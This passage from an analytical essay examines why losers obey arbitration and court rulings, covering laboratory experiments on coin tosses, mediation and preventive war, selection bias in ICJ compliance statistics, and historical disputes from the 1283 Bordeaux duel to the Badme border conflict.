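| Average spending per player in a fight | 28.6 | 24.6 | 18.6 |
| Average payoff per player | 37.0 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

Most losers obeyed in all three versions, although nothing forced them to. The published version of the paper, Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2015), reports the same pattern.

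Much of this obedience may come from the repeated rounds. Two players who always obey the coin each earn 50 francs per round on average, compared with 25 from fighting. A loser who refuses gains 25 immediately but loses 25 in every later round if the other player stops cooperating. With 15 rounds left, the loser risks 375 francs to gain 25. Because everyone knows which round is the last, standard theory predicts that losers will refuse in that round and therefore in every earlier one, but people often cooperate in such games anyway. The experiment therefore shows that losers will often obey when they expect to face the same opponent again over equally valuable prizes, but it doesn't show what a loser would do in a single dispute.

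Kimbrough and colleagues also mention that the coin may help the players coordinate, as random messages did in McAdams and Nadler's Hawk/Dove experiment. But here, a player who loses the coin flip and expects the winner to spend 25 francs can still earn 25 on average by spending the same. The coin therefore cannot make it better to yield within a single round, so coordination would have to work through the later rounds.

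### Why paying might go with obeying

Losers were more likely to obey when both players had paid for the toss, but choosing a free toss made no statistically significant difference (58 versus 61 percent). If losers obeyed because they felt bound by the toss, that feeling seems to require more than having agreed to it.

Players might also obey to avoid wasting the 5 francs they had paid. Kimbrough and colleagues find this implausible because a fight was worth more than the fee. The argument is weak, since people who worry about wasting money already spent don't make that comparison. Losers might also obey because they fear an angry winner. Winners did not outspend losers in the fights that followed a refusal, but they could still have retaliated by refusing to toss in later rounds.

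Kimbrough and colleagues favor an explanation based on signaling and self-selection. A player who intends to defy the coin has little reason to pay for it, so those who pay are more likely to be cooperative. The partner can infer this from the payment, which may make the partner more willing to obey. Pairs who paid for the toss more often also tended to obey it more often. Choosing a free toss revealed much less about a player's intentions, and one pair tossed the coin in every round but never obeyed it.

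The experiment can't separate selection from signaling, because the same payment does both. It did not include a version that imposed both the toss and the fee, which would at least have shown whether the expense alone makes people obey.

With the fee, losers obeyed the coin more often (78 percent did), but it settled only 20 percent of rounds, compared with 54 percent when the toss was compulsory. A court that discouraged uncooperative states from coming could also have a high compliance rate yet prevent fewer wars.

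However, some pairs avoided the coin without fighting hard. In the version with the fee, five pairs never tossed during these rounds but spent so little on fighting that they earned a combined average of more than 90 francs per round, the most they could have earned by paying for the toss every time. They had found a cheap way to settle their disputes without a third party. Such pairs help explain why average payoffs differed much less than the rate of settlement.

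### A mediator in the laboratory

The theory of mediation predicts that someone with no information, money or power can still prevent wars by hearing each side in private. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila tested this prediction in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (2020), with 12 sessions of 12 participants each, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. Pairs divided a prize of 100, which shrank to 70 if they fought. In a fight, a strong player took all 70 against a weak one, and equally strong players got 35 each. The computer changed the pairs at random every round, so nobody could build a reputation with a particular partner.

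Each player knew only its own strength. With direct talks, both players sent each other a message about their strength and then made demands. With a mediator, they sent their messages privately to the mediator and received a recommendation that either could reject. In one mediated version, a computer followed the theoretically best plan, which the experimenters displayed on a screen. In another, a participant acted as mediator and was free, whatever the players reported, to recommend 50 each, to recommend 70 for one player and 30 for the other, or to quit.

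In half the sessions, each player had an even chance of being strong. The computer then proceeded as follows:

1. If both players reported weakness, it recommended 50 each.
2. If only one reported strength, it recommended 70 for that player five times in eight, and 50 each otherwise.
3. If both reported strength, it recommended 50 each half the time and otherwise quit, which meant a fight.

If everyone is honest and accepts, this plan prevents 87.5 percent of fights, compared with at most 80 percent for direct talks. In the other sessions, each player had only a one-in-three chance of being strong. The best plan for those sessions reveals which opponents are weak, and its predicted peace rate of 77.8 percent is no higher than direct talks can achieve at best.

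| | Direct talks | Participant as mediator | Computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Even chance of being strong** | | | |
| Weak players who reported weakness | 31% | 38% | 57% |
| Disputes settled peacefully | 57% | 50% | 55% |
| **One-in-three chance of being strong** | | | |
| Weak players who reported weakness | 30% | 49% | 64% |
| Disputes settled peacefully | 49% | 40% | 46% |

Weak players were much more honest with the computer than with their opponents, but this did not lead to more peace. The small differences between direct talks and the computer mediator are not statistically significant. Participants who acted as mediators did somewhat worse. After two reports of strength, they quit only 36 percent of the time, while the computer quit half the time, even though they earned more for quitting than for making a recommendation that someone rejected.

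### Why honesty did not bring peace

When each player is equally likely to be strong or weak, the computer's plan depends on strong players accepting 50 without knowing whether the opponent is weak. If everyone is honest, a strong player offered 50 has a 4-in-7 chance of facing a strong opponent and a 3-in-7 chance of facing a weak one. Fighting is then worth 4/7 of 35 plus 3/7 of 70 on average, which equals the 50 offered, so the player can accept.

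If 40 percent of weak players claim to be strong, the chance that the opponent is weak rises from 43 to 46 percent by Bayes' rule, and fighting is worth about 51. Every strong player should then refuse an offer of 50. Casella and colleagues prove that even the slightest dishonesty makes refusal the better choice. If all strong players refused 50, the plan would bring peace in only 56 percent of disputes, even if everyone reported honestly.

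Strong players who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of the offers of 50 they received. They accepted the rest, a larger share than theory predicts when some weak players lie. Refusing those offers would have earned them only slightly more. Fights also broke out because weak players who claimed to be strong made the computer quit more often. Only 5 of the 72 participants in these sessions always followed the intended strategy.

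When strength was less common, many strong players claimed to be weak and then rejected the recommendations they received. They lost nothing by this, because a strong player gets 70 from a weak opponent with or without a fight, but it did prevent some peaceful settlements. Casella and colleagues suggest that some players may have preferred to decide for themselves whether to fight, instead of leaving it to the computer.

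These results weaken the theoretical claim that a mediator can do as well as an arbitrator. An arbitrator who enforced the computer's recommendations would have faced the same false reports but no rejections. Consider the disputes in which each player had an even chance of being strong. Even if every strong player and every weak player who didn't admit weakness had claimed strength, the computer would have quit in about 26 percent of these disputes. Enforcing its recommendations in the rest would have brought peace in 74 percent, compared with the observed 55 percent. This is a rough estimate, because players might have reported differently to an arbitrator whose decisions they could not reject.

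A less ambitious mediation plan might also do better. Suppose the computer always recommended 70 for a strong player facing a weak one, but recommended 50 each to two strong players only one time in five. Honest players would then reach peace 80 percent of the time. Offers would reveal more about the opponent, but strong players would still accept them even if a few players lied. Casella and colleagues calculated this result but did not test the plan. They also urge caution about the earlier finding that mediation discourages arming, because that finding relies on the more fragile plan.

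### Enforcing a promise about the future

In these experiments, the balance of power does not change during a dispute. But in *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) studied a declining power that can attack before its rival becomes stronger. They recruited 230 students in Nanjing for three versions of the game, each with 20 rounds and a new random partner every round.

Each round has two stages, and the players divide 10 tokens in each. The rising player makes an offer, and the declining player either accepts it or fights for all 20 tokens, which loses each side 5 tokens. The declining player has an 80 percent chance of winning in the first stage but only 30 percent in the second, so fighting immediately is worth 11 tokens to it. The rising player can give it at most 10 in the first stage and cannot commit to giving anything in the second, so theory predicts a fight.

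In another version, the declining player starts with a 70 percent chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 9 tokens, which the rising player can match immediately. The last version keeps the original odds, but the computer enforces the rising player's promise about the second stage. Theory predicts no fighting in either version.

Declining players fought in the first stage 56.6 percent of the time in the original game. They did so 41.0 percent of the time when the shift in power was smaller and 44.3 percent when the computer enforced the promise. Both reductions are statistically significant but much smaller than predicted.

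Low offers help explain why enforcement did not prevent more fighting. In the version with enforced promises, 42 percent of the rising players' combined offers were below the 11 tokens that the declining player could expect from fighting. Declining players fought after 60 percent of these low offers and 32 percent of the higher ones. Similarly, a court's power to enforce an award will not persuade a state to accept adjudication if the state expects the award to be too small.

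Unenforced promises had no detectable effect. In the original game, rising players who reached the second stage offered an average of 0.47 tokens, and declining players seem to have expected this. In 11 percent of these cases, the declining player still chose to fight, although fighting at that stage was worth only one token on average. These players were plausibly angry at an unfair offer. Real states might also reject an award because it seems unfair, even when they would gain by obeying it.

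In further sessions of the original game, declining players fought less when players could exchange free-form messages or kept the same partner. Raising the cost of fighting from 5 to 9 tokens almost eliminated early fights when the rising player's first offer was large enough. All three changes make peace easier without an outside enforcer, but only the higher cost removes the theoretical reason to fight.

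### Would language models obey?

The tests of AI agents on a power grid and in a mobile network, described earlier, provide little evidence about whether a losing agent would obey a ruling, because the loser could not take the resource by force in either test.

The coin toss without enforcement would be a better test of obedience. Researchers could give two language models a contest that the loser of the toss could still enter, then vary whether the models met again and whether they knew which round was the last. If a model obeyed only when it expected more rounds, that would suggest it obeyed for the sake of future gains. If it also obeyed in a single round, it might be following a habit learned in training or an instruction to cooperate. Researchers would then need to change the wording and the payoffs to see whether it still obeyed when defiance became more profitable.

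Better calculation would not necessarily make agents more peaceful. In the mediation experiment, many strong players accepted 50 although they could have earned slightly more on average by fighting. An agent that reliably noticed that difference would refuse whenever it thought even a few opponents were lying. The best mediation plan would prevent fewer wars between such agents than between careless ones, unless the agents could prove their reports were true. The less ambitious plan would suit them better because it still works when there are a few lies.

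### Small stakes and a guaranteed payment

In the three versions where theory predicted no fighting, because of a binding coin, a small shift in power or an enforced promise, players still fought 40 to 44 percent of the time. These figures are not reliable estimates of how often states would fight, because the players risked very little. In the preventive-war game, the declining player could expect to gain only one token, or about 3 cents, by fighting instead of accepting 10 tokens. A government with its survival at stake would probably calculate more carefully, but it would also have more to lose by obeying an unfavorable verdict.

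The prize was also the same size in every round. Reputation is most likely to work under this condition, because the value of future cooperation can easily exceed the prize in dispute. To test obedience in a dispute more like a major war, the experimenters could make one round worth 50 times as much as the others and see whether the loser still accepted the coin's result.

Students also decide for themselves, whereas a government may have to satisfy generals and rival factions. A student who gives up a prize will not lose office or face a stronger neighbor afterward. The experiments leave out what can happen after a war, when the loser may hide weapons and the winner may have to occupy territory.

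Even when the coin toss was not binding, the experimenter enforced the result of the fight that followed. The computer collected what both players had spent, paid the winner and restored both to equal strength for the next round. The experiment therefore shows how people treat a verdict they can reject when they know a fight will settle the matter and leave both sides able to continue. States have no such assurance about war, which might make them more willing than students to obey a verdict, or less willing if obeying would leave them exposed to a later attack.

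The experiments are more informative about causes. Researchers could change one rule at a time, so the difference between an imposed toss and one that players had to pay for does not depend on which disputes arose. They could also observe losers who had never agreed to the toss, and who obeyed it in 58 percent of their decisions. Records of international courts contain few comparable cases, because states usually appear before a court only after consenting to its jurisdiction.

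## The statistical record of international rulings

States that take a dispute over land or water to an international court nearly always carry out the ruling. *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* (Mitchell and Hensel, 2007) lists every such ruling up to May 2007 by the International Court of Justice (ICJ) and its interwar predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice (PCIJ). Mitchell and Hensel count a ruling as obeyed if both sides accepted and implemented its terms, which usually ended the claim. They judged this from press reports, diplomatic histories and reference works on boundaries.

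| Subject of the ruling | Obeyed | Obeyed after a further appeal | Not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Rivers | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Maritime areas | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 3 | 1 |

The one failure concerned a dam project that Hungary and Slovakia had agreed to build together. The court found both governments at fault in 1997, and a decade later they were still discussing how to comply. Both were democracies. In nine of the other disputes neither side was a democracy, and both sides eventually complied.

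Twenty-nine rulings in more than 80 years is a small sample. If states obeyed only 90 percent of territorial rulings in the long run, they would still obey 16 in a row nearly one time in five. The stakes were also often modest. Only one territorial ruling was between two major powers, Britain and France, and it concerned some islets in the English Channel.

The compliance rate also depends on which cases count. Mitchell and Hensel leave out six disputes that the ICJ decided it could not hear, and about two dozen cases that did not directly concern a claim to land or water. In *A Theory of International Adjudication*, the law professors Posner and Yoo consider the ICJ's work more broadly and describe compliance as "more than occasional, although not routine". They mention the court's rulings that the United States had violated international law by executing foreign nationals. For years, American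 courts and state governments had refused to delay such executions so that the ICJ could hear the claims.

### Rulings compared with negotiated agreements

The list of rulings accompanies *International institutions and compliance with agreements* (2007), which examines a wider set of agreements over fewer places and years, because rulings alone cannot show whether states would have done as well without a court. Mitchell and Hensel chose territorial, river and maritime claims as a hard test because the two sides want opposite things. They conclude that states are more likely to carry out an agreement when an international institution took an active part in reaching it.

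*Decision Control and the Pursuit of Binding Conflict Management* (Gent and Shannon 2011) reports that researchers have found a good deal of evidence that arbitration and adjudication are highly effective at ending conflicts, although states rarely use them. Part of their advantage over negotiation may come from how researchers define success. A court that hears a case normally issues a ruling, while a round of talks may end without an agreement. Suppose 100 rounds of talks produce 30 agreements and states carry out 27 of them, while 100 court cases produce 100 rulings and states carry out 90. States honor 90 percent of the outcomes either way, but 90 percent of the court cases settle the dispute, compared with 27 percent of the rounds of talks.

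Talks are also easier to repeat. If each round independently had a 27 percent chance of settling a dispute, seven rounds would settle 89 percent of disputes. A fair comparison would have to include the time and money each method takes.

The type of claim can also distort the comparison. Owsiak and Mitchell, in *Conflict Management in Land, River, and Maritime Claims*, find that states tend to handle land claims through bilateral talks and arbitration, river claims through non-binding third-party methods, and maritime claims through multilateral talks and legal processes. If a study pooled all three, an apparent difference between courts and mediators could partly reflect differences between maritime and river claims.

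In a thesis on territorial conflicts, Prawer argues that little is known about what causes arbitration's high success rates or whether they would recur elsewhere. He also argues that most arbitrations and court cases are better understood as attempts to manage a conflict than to resolve it. On that view, a ruling could be useful even if the territorial claim remained, as long as it kept the two sides from fighting.

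### How selection can mislead

*Legitimizing Dispute Settlement* (Allee and Huth 2006) covers 1,490 rounds of talks in 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995. States turned to a court or arbitrator in only 30 of those rounds, or 2 percent. The disputes that states submit may therefore be very different from those they don't.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 disputes arise and there is no court. In 800 of them, both sides could accept losing, and 5 percent of these disputes would end in war. The other 200 involve vital interests, and half of them would end in war. The total would be 140 wars.

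Now suppose states submit only 100 of the minor disputes. Losers obey 90 percent of the rulings, and the disputes in which they disobey are as likely to lead to war as before. The expected number of wars in those 100 disputes falls from 5 to 0.5. The court prevents only about 3 percent of all wars, even though its compliance rate is 90 percent.

A researcher who compared these 100 disputes with the other 900 would overestimate the court's effect. War follows 15 percent of the disputes that stay out of court and 0.5 percent of those that go to court, so the court would seem to have prevented 14.5 wars, more than three times the true number.

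The error can also run the other way. Suppose the court instead heard 100 of the vital disputes, and losers obeyed only half the rulings:

| | Court hears 100 minor disputes | Court hears 100 vital disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate | 90% | 50% |
| Expected wars in these disputes without the court | 5 | 50 |
| Expected wars in these disputes with the court | 0.5 | 25 |
| Wars prevented | 4.5 | 25 |
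| Disputes in court that end in war | 0.5% | 25% |
| Other disputes that end in war | 15% | 10% |

The court with the worse compliance record prevents more than five times as many wars as the other court, but a simple comparison would make it appear to cause wars.

### Which disputes states submit

Some evidence suggests that courts receive difficult disputes. McDowell (2018) argues that states go to court mainly because talks and mediation have failed. Other explanations rely on factors such as democracy and relative power, but these change too slowly to easily explain why two states litigate in one year and not another. Allee and Huth find that leaders are more likely to choose a legal ruling when they are highly accountable to a domestic opposition and when the dispute matters a great deal to the public. *Capacity, Commitment, and Compliance* (Simmons 2002) similarly links agreements to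 arbitrate with governments that cannot get concessions approved by their own political systems.

But a dispute that is hard to settle may still be unlikely to cause a war. Two governments that would not fight over a strip of land can still argue about it for decades, because neither wants to be the one that signed it away. Either could accept losing the land in a court ruling. Such disputes would reach court after many failed talks, and governments would usually comply with the rulings, but the court would have prevented few wars.

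Allee and Huth include talks that did not lead to court, so they can study which states choose a ruling, but their finding does not show what the ruling achieved. A statistical correction for selection would ideally use a factor that leads states to court without otherwise affecting whether they obey. Domestic opposition is a poor candidate because it may also stop a leader from handing over the land after losing.

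Following the same claim through several attempts at settlement would help isolate the effect of a ruling, since the rivals and the territory stay the same. In *Examining conflict management technique sequences in international claims*, Bakaki and Mehrl study whether the order of binding and non-binding methods affects how claims end, and note that earlier research mostly treats each method in isolation. If mediation narrows a dispute to one river crossing and a court then rules on the crossing, researchers should not attribute the whole settlement to the court. Even this approach cannot rule out that the states went to court because something else had changed, such as a new government that already wanted to settle.

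Compliance rates also leave out disputes that end before a ruling. If two states have accepted the same court in advance, the one with the weaker legal case may concede early or never make the claim. *International Tribunals*, a law review article, argues that a tribunal exists to promote compliance with the underlying legal rule and should be judged by how well it does so. Ginsburg and McAdams call compliance with the rule primary compliance and compliance with a court's decision secondary compliance. A court could promote primary compliance effectively while hearing very few cases.

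### Rulings against the stronger side

In Gent and Shannon's 2014 model, states go to court only when they expect a ruling that reflects their relative power. Gent and Shannon tested the model on arbitral and court rulings about territory and found that states were less likely to comply when the ruling required greater concessions from the stronger side.

The theory of self-enforcing verdicts predicts that a state will accept a ruling if it expects to do no better by defying it and fighting. If fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 15 percent of the prize, a state with a 60 percent chance of winning can expect 45 percent from war, so it will accept an equal division. A state with an 80 percent chance can expect 65 percent, so it will accept an equal division only if defiance carries a further penalty worth at least 15 percent of the prize.

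Gent and Shannon's test includes only disputes that had already reached a ruling, so differences between states that accept adjudication and those that refuse it cannot directly explain the result. This avoids only part of the selection problem. Judges may avoid ruling heavily against a powerful state that they expect to defy them, and such a state may refuse adjudication if it expects an unfavorable ruling. The rulings most likely to provoke defiance would then be missing from the data, and the true effect of power could be larger than the observed effect.

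Gent and Shannon's result also limits how much outside pressure can explain. If defying a ruling always did a state serious harm, it should make little difference which side had to concede more. Simmons likewise describes governments as weighing the loss of valuable territory against damage to their reputation at home and abroad. Reputation may matter in many cases, but Gent and Shannon's finding suggests that it does not always outweigh what a strong state could gain by refusing to comply.

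### Judges chosen by the parties

If rulings must stay close to what each side could win by force, the way states choose judges should affect compliance. Posner and Yoo call a tribunal dependent if the parties appoint its judges for a particular dispute, as in a typical arbitration, where each state names one arbitrator and those two name a third. They call a tribunal independent if its judges hold fixed terms and take office before the dispute arises, as at the ICJ.

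Posner and Yoo argue that dependent tribunals resolve disputes more successfully than independent ones. Two states in a border dispute may be willing to accept any outcome within a certain range to avoid war or other coercion. Arbitrators who want the states to use them again have a reason to stay within that range, while judges with secure positions can follow a legal principle or an ideal outside it. In the usual example, where A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, both states would accept a ruling that gave A between 0.45 and 0.75 of the prize, but independent judges might decide that A was legally entitled to only 0.3.

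Posner and Yoo argue against Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter, two legal scholars who drew up a checklist for effective international courts in 1997. The checklist includes respected judges with substantial terms, the ability to investigate facts independently, binding decisions, careful legal reasoning, and judgments based on principle rather than power. Helfer and Slaughter derived it from the European Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights, which had been unusually successful at getting states to comply. They acknowledged that a court's success also depends on the states' domestic institutions and their relations with one another.

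Posner and Yoo reply that the European Court of Justice succeeded because of Europe's political and economic unification, so it is a poor model for other courts. The European record also doesn't separate the effect of independence from that of enforcement. Robert Keohane, Andrew Moravcsik and Slaughter argue that tribunals constrain states more when private parties can bring cases and domestic legal systems enforce the judgments. A government that disobeys such a tribunal may therefore face its own courts, which gives it a much stronger reason to comply than a judge's independence alone would give two armed states.

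A dependent tribunal can have a higher compliance rate than an independent court and still settle fewer disputes. Suppose arbitrators hear 50 disputes that both sides want to submit, and losers obey 47 of the rulings, a rate of 94 percent. An independent court with compulsory jurisdiction hears the same 50 and another 50 that one side would have kept away from arbitrators. If losers obey 47 rulings in the first group and 30 in the second, the court's compliance rate is only 77 percent, but it has settled 30 more disputes than the arbitrators. Posner and Yoo would answer that states are reluctant to give such a court jurisdiction at all. If it heard only 40 disputes, it would settle fewer than the arbitrators even if losers obeyed every ruling.

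The comparison therefore needs each kind of tribunal's compliance rate, the number of disputes it attracts, and some measure of how dangerous those disputes were. Posner and Yoo concede that selection effects and other problems with the evidence prevent a firm conclusion. Their argument about incentives fits Gent and Shannon's results better than the advice to ignore power does, at least for territorial disputes with no one to enforce the ruling.

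### Why the losers obeyed

A court might prevent war by revealing information, by giving both sides a focal point, or by making states worse off if they defy it. All three explanations predict that losers will often obey, and Mitchell and Hensel's list of 29 rulings contains only one failure, which is too little variation to tell the explanations apart.

Ginsburg and McAdams reviewed the ICJ's entire docket and report strong support for their theory that courts work by clarifying conventions and facts. They group the cases that fit the theory into disputes over borders, other property-like claims, and diplomatic and other immunities. They treat the use of force as a limit on what the court can do. This contrast is more informative than the overall compliance rate. Two neighbors may care more about agreeing on a border than about where it runs, but a state that gains by attacking its neighbor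 does not need help coordinating.

But the contrast could also come from selection. Both governments often choose to take a border dispute to court, while a government accused of using force is more likely to be there against its will and may have more at stake. Low compliance in use-of-force cases would therefore be consistent with a focal point theory, a weak penalty for defiance, or an unwillingness to accept the court's authority.

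*Bringing Law to the Table* (Huth, Croco and Appel 2013) looks for focal points in negotiated settlements of territorial disputes since 1945. Huth, Croco and Appel argue that when the legal principles are clear and one state has the better claim, that state will seek and get better terms. Because the settlements were negotiated, their terms do not depend on a judge's authority. The law could still have influenced them because states feared what would happen in court, or because other governments were more willing to support the side with the better claim.

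Ginsburg and McAdams's theory also implies that a court may contribute most when the law is unclear, because states that can already see whose claim is stronger have a focal point without a judge. Under the theory, a judge can help other states by choosing one reading of an ambiguous rule or by correcting a mistaken belief about the facts. Comparing disputes over known documents with disputes in which the court uncovered new evidence could help separate these two roles.

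Sattler, Spilker and Bernauer (2010) propose a way to test whether dispute settlement at the World Trade Organization mainly enforces rules or clarifies them. If it mainly enforces them, disputes in which powerful domestic interests back each government should be the most likely to escalate and the hardest to resolve. If it mainly clarifies them, complex disputes should escalate, but only until the first panel rules, because the governments will then know how to comply. If the same reasoning applies to borders, disputes over unclear treaties should end soon after a ruling, while disputes over valuable land should continue unless defying the ruling has serious consequences.

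Domestic cover, which Allee and Huth emphasize, could help even a leader who already knows the military odds, has no doubt about what the other side will do and faces no foreign penalty for defiance. They find that publicly important disputes are more likely to go to court. This supports their explanation, because a general democratic preference for courts would not by itself explain why the same kind of government litigates some disputes and negotiates others. Showing that the cover works would require evidence from after the ruling, such as whether leaders who lose land in court stay in office longer than those who concede similar land in talks.

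## Six disputes submitted to a judge or a duel

The history of a single dispute can help explain why the loser obeyed or refused, because it includes what the loser could have gained by fighting and the consequences of any refusal. The earliest of these six disputes led to plans for a duel in 1283, and the latest is still before the ICJ. These disputes can't show how often states obey, since several are famous for the loser's refusal.

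### Bordeaux, 1283: a duel for Sicily

In March 1282 the people of Palermo rose against their French king, Charles of Anjou. Other Sicilian towns joined them and drove out his men, and the island soon accepted Peter III of Aragon as king. Peter's wife was the daughter of Manfred, whom Charles had overthrown in 1266. From then on, as Péquignot (2024) writes in *Les tractations et les paix des historiens*, Charles and Peter both held the title of king of Sicily.

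By the end of the year Peter had the advantage. According to Muntaner's *Chronicle*, which is strongly biased toward Peter, Charles had lost control of the sea, was running out of supplies and expected his mainland provinces to rebel too. He sent messengers to accuse Peter of invading without a formal challenge, and Peter offered to defend his honor in combat. They agreed that each would bring a hundred knights to Bordeaux, which belonged to Edward I of England, and that Edward would preside.

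The duel would have been far less destructive than the war, but it offered Peter poor odds. Suppose he had a 70 percent chance of keeping Sicily by ordinary war, and each side would lose the equivalent of 15 percent of the island's value in the war but only 2 percent in the duel. He should have refused any duel that gave him less than a 57 percent chance of winning, and a fight between equal numbers of knights would have given him closer to 50 percent.

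Muntaner blames Peter's youth and hot blood, and writes that this was the only time anyone tricked Peter in war. In Muntaner's account, Charles mainly wanted the delay, because subjects who were about to rebel would wait to see who won the duel. Charles also asked for a truce until then. Peter refused, crossed to the mainland and captured Reggio.

Nobody could make either king keep the agreement. Each swore on the Gospels to appear and to bring no more than his hundred knights, and a king who broke his oath would be a perjurer. The terms Muntaner lists do not cover how the loser would hand over Sicily. Pope Martin IV, who supported Charles, forbade Edward to preside and declared Peter deposed as king of Aragon. Charles then arrived at Bordeaux with his nephew, Philip III of France, and thousands of French knights. *Battle of Malta (8 June 1283)* (2019), a chapter in a book on Peter's admiral,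 concludes that Charles and Philip planned an ambush, with the excuse that Philip had never agreed to the terms.

Edward's official in Bordeaux warned that he could not guarantee Peter's safety. Muntaner writes that Peter came anyway, disguised as a horse dealer's squire, and met the official at the dueling ground on the appointed day. The disguise may be an embellishment, but in a letter dated that June, Peter also claimed that he had gone to Bordeaux and that the official would not protect him.

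Both kings had come to Bordeaux, so each could claim to have kept his oath and accuse the other of breaking it. The threat of disgrace therefore had little force. *Battle of Malta (8 June 1283)* calls the affair a "chivalric charade" that neither king meant to go through with. A week later Peter's admiral defeated one of Charles's fleets off Malta. The war continued in several phases until a treaty in 1302 left an Aragonese prince in control of Sicily.

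### The Beagle Channel: an award and a mediator

Picton, Lennox and Nueva are small islands near the southern tip of South America. Argentina and Chile both claimed them, mainly because of the sea around them. As states began to claim fishing and seabed rights far from shore, Argentina feared that Chile would use the islands to claim part of the Atlantic. Argentina had the larger and better-equipped forces, and Chile also had to worry about an attack by Peru.

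In 1971 Argentina and Chile agreed to arbitration under a 1902 treaty that made the British Crown the arbitrator. Because Argentina had its own dispute with Britain over the Falklands, five judges from the International Court of Justice would decide the case, and Britain could only accept or reject their decision. The award, announced in May 1977, gave all three disputed islands to Chile.

Argentina's military government declared the award void in January 1978, alleging that the judges had misdescribed its case and exceeded their powers. After talks with Chile failed, it prepared to invade in December. Its fleet was already at sea when Pope John Paul II offered to send an envoy and the government called off the attack. In January 1979 both governments asked the pope to mediate and promised not to use force.

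In 1980 the pope proposed that Chile keep the islands and that the two countries share much of the surrounding sea. Chile accepted, but Argentina did not. It settled only after losing the Falklands War in 1982 and returning to elected government in 1983. About four-fifths of Argentine voters approved the terms in a referendum, and in November 1984 the two countries signed a treaty that left Chile the islands and gave Argentina most of the disputed waters to the east.

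An example with invented numbers shows why separating the islands from the waters could matter so much. Suppose the islands are worth 0.3 of the prize and the waters 0.7, and war is worth 0.45 to Argentina and 0.25 to Chile. If whoever owns the islands also gets the waters, the award of the islands to Chile leaves Argentina with nothing, so Argentina prefers war. If Chile gets the islands and Argentina gets the waters, both do better than they would by fighting.

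The pope's offer probably helped to prevent a war in 1978, since it gave the junta a respectable way to stop. The final settlement is harder to credit to him, because Argentina had not acted on a similar proposal for almost four years. Argentina's defeat in the Falklands and its new government explain the timing better. The 1977 award still mattered, because neither the pope's proposal nor the treaty took the islands away from Chile.

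### The Aouzou Strip: a complete loss that the loser accepted

The Aouzou Strip is a band of desert in northern Chad, about 100 kilometers wide, that many people believed contained uranium. Libya occupied it in 1973 and fought in Chad on and off for the next 14 years. Libya had far more tanks and aircraft, but in 1987 Chadian troops in light trucks, with French support, drove Libyan forces out of most of the north. The Chadians also captured the town of Aouzou, lost it within weeks, and raided an air base inside Libya. A ceasefire followed in September, with Libya still holding the strip.

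In 1989 the two governments agreed to seek a political settlement for a year and, if that failed, to go to the ICJ. Libya argued there that no boundary had ever been fixed, and claimed a much larger part of Chad than the strip. In February 1994 the court ruled by 16 votes to 1 that a 1955 treaty between France and Libya had fixed the boundary, and that the whole strip belonged to Chad.

In April Libya agreed to withdraw, and by the end of May its troops had left. A small team of UN observers watched them go but had no power to force them out.

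The ruling gave Libya nothing, but Libya had already learned how badly another war could go, and the strip had little proven value. Losing the whole strip may therefore have been better for Libya than fighting. Chad's threat to fight was also credible, because Chad had attacked successfully in 1987.

Libya may also have had other reasons to withdraw. The UN had imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992 over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, and defying the UN's main court would have made them harder to lift. Chad also had a new president, Idriss Déby, who had taken power in 1990 with Libyan help, so Libya had less reason to want a military foothold there. But neither the sanctions nor the friendlier government had led Libya to leave before the ruling. The judgment at least affected the timing of the withdrawal, and it let Muammar Gaddafi yield to a court instead of to an army that had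 beaten his.

### Badme: an award against the side that won the war

Badme is a small town on the border between Ethiopia and Eritrea. Eritrean troops entered it in 1998, starting a war that killed tens of thousands of people. Gedamu writes in *Ethiopia and Eritrea Are On Edge Again* that Ethiopia won, and its troops held the town when the fighting stopped.

In the Algiers Agreement of December 2000, Ethiopia and Eritrea promised to accept a boundary commission's decision as final and binding. Each government appointed two of the commission's five members. The agreement required the commission to apply colonial treaties and international law and barred it from deciding by what seemed fair, so the commission could not adjust the border to reflect who had won the war.

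Both sides apparently expected to win, and both claimed victory when the commission ruled in April 2002. The ruling defined the border by coordinates and did not make clear which country Badme was in. The commission later confirmed that it was in Eritrea. In 2003 Ethiopia's prime minister, Meles Zenawi, called the decision illegal and unjust and asked for another way to settle the disputed areas. He accepted the decision "in principle" the next year, but Ethiopian troops stayed.

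Ethiopia suffered little for defying the ruling. Western governments kept giving it aid and valued it as an ally against Islamist groups in Somalia. The Security Council repeatedly urged it to comply but never punished it for refusing. In 2009 the Council imposed sanctions on Eritrea instead, over its alleged support for armed groups in Somalia. Complying might have hurt Ethiopia's leaders much more, because they would have had to explain why so many soldiers had died for a town they were giving away.

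Ethiopia changed its position in 2018, when its new prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, accepted the decision unconditionally. Yeni Akit's *Eritre-Etiyopya arasında yaşanan akılalmaz olay* connects the reconciliation to a common opponent, the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), which had dominated Ethiopia's government during the border war. allAfrica's *The Rivalry Between Ethiopia and Eritrea Is Reshaping Tigray* (2026) similarly argues that the peace agreement made it easier for the two governments to fight together in Tigray than to cooperate on borders. A new alliance therefore explains Ethiopia's acceptance better than delayed respect for the ruling does.

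Eritrean troops fought alongside Ethiopia's army in Tigray from 2020 to 2022, but Ethiopia now accuses Eritrea of backing the TPLF, which Eritrea denies. Eritrea broke off diplomatic relations on 1 October 2026. According to The Rio Times' *Why Ethiopia and Eritrea Are Near War in 2026* (2026), the conflict monitor ACLED found that no army controlled Badme for about a month, until Eritrean forces returned around 15 November.

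On 26 November, Ethiopian forces and a Tigrayan ally took the nearby village of Gual Gemhalo, according to ACLED records cited in The Rio Times' *Ethiopian Army Gains Ground Near Eritrea* (2026). Arab News' *Fears of an Ethiopian-Eritrean clash after renewed border tensions* (2026) reports that they were still advancing toward the border a few days later. Accounts of direct fighting between the Ethiopian and Eritrean armies remain disputed.

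The dispute is also no longer mainly about Badme. Abiy wants Red Sea access for landlocked Ethiopia, and Eritrea fears for its port of Assab. Even if Ethiopia had handed over Badme in 2002, the ruling would not have settled the dispute over sea access.

### Preah Vihear: a temple without the rest of the border

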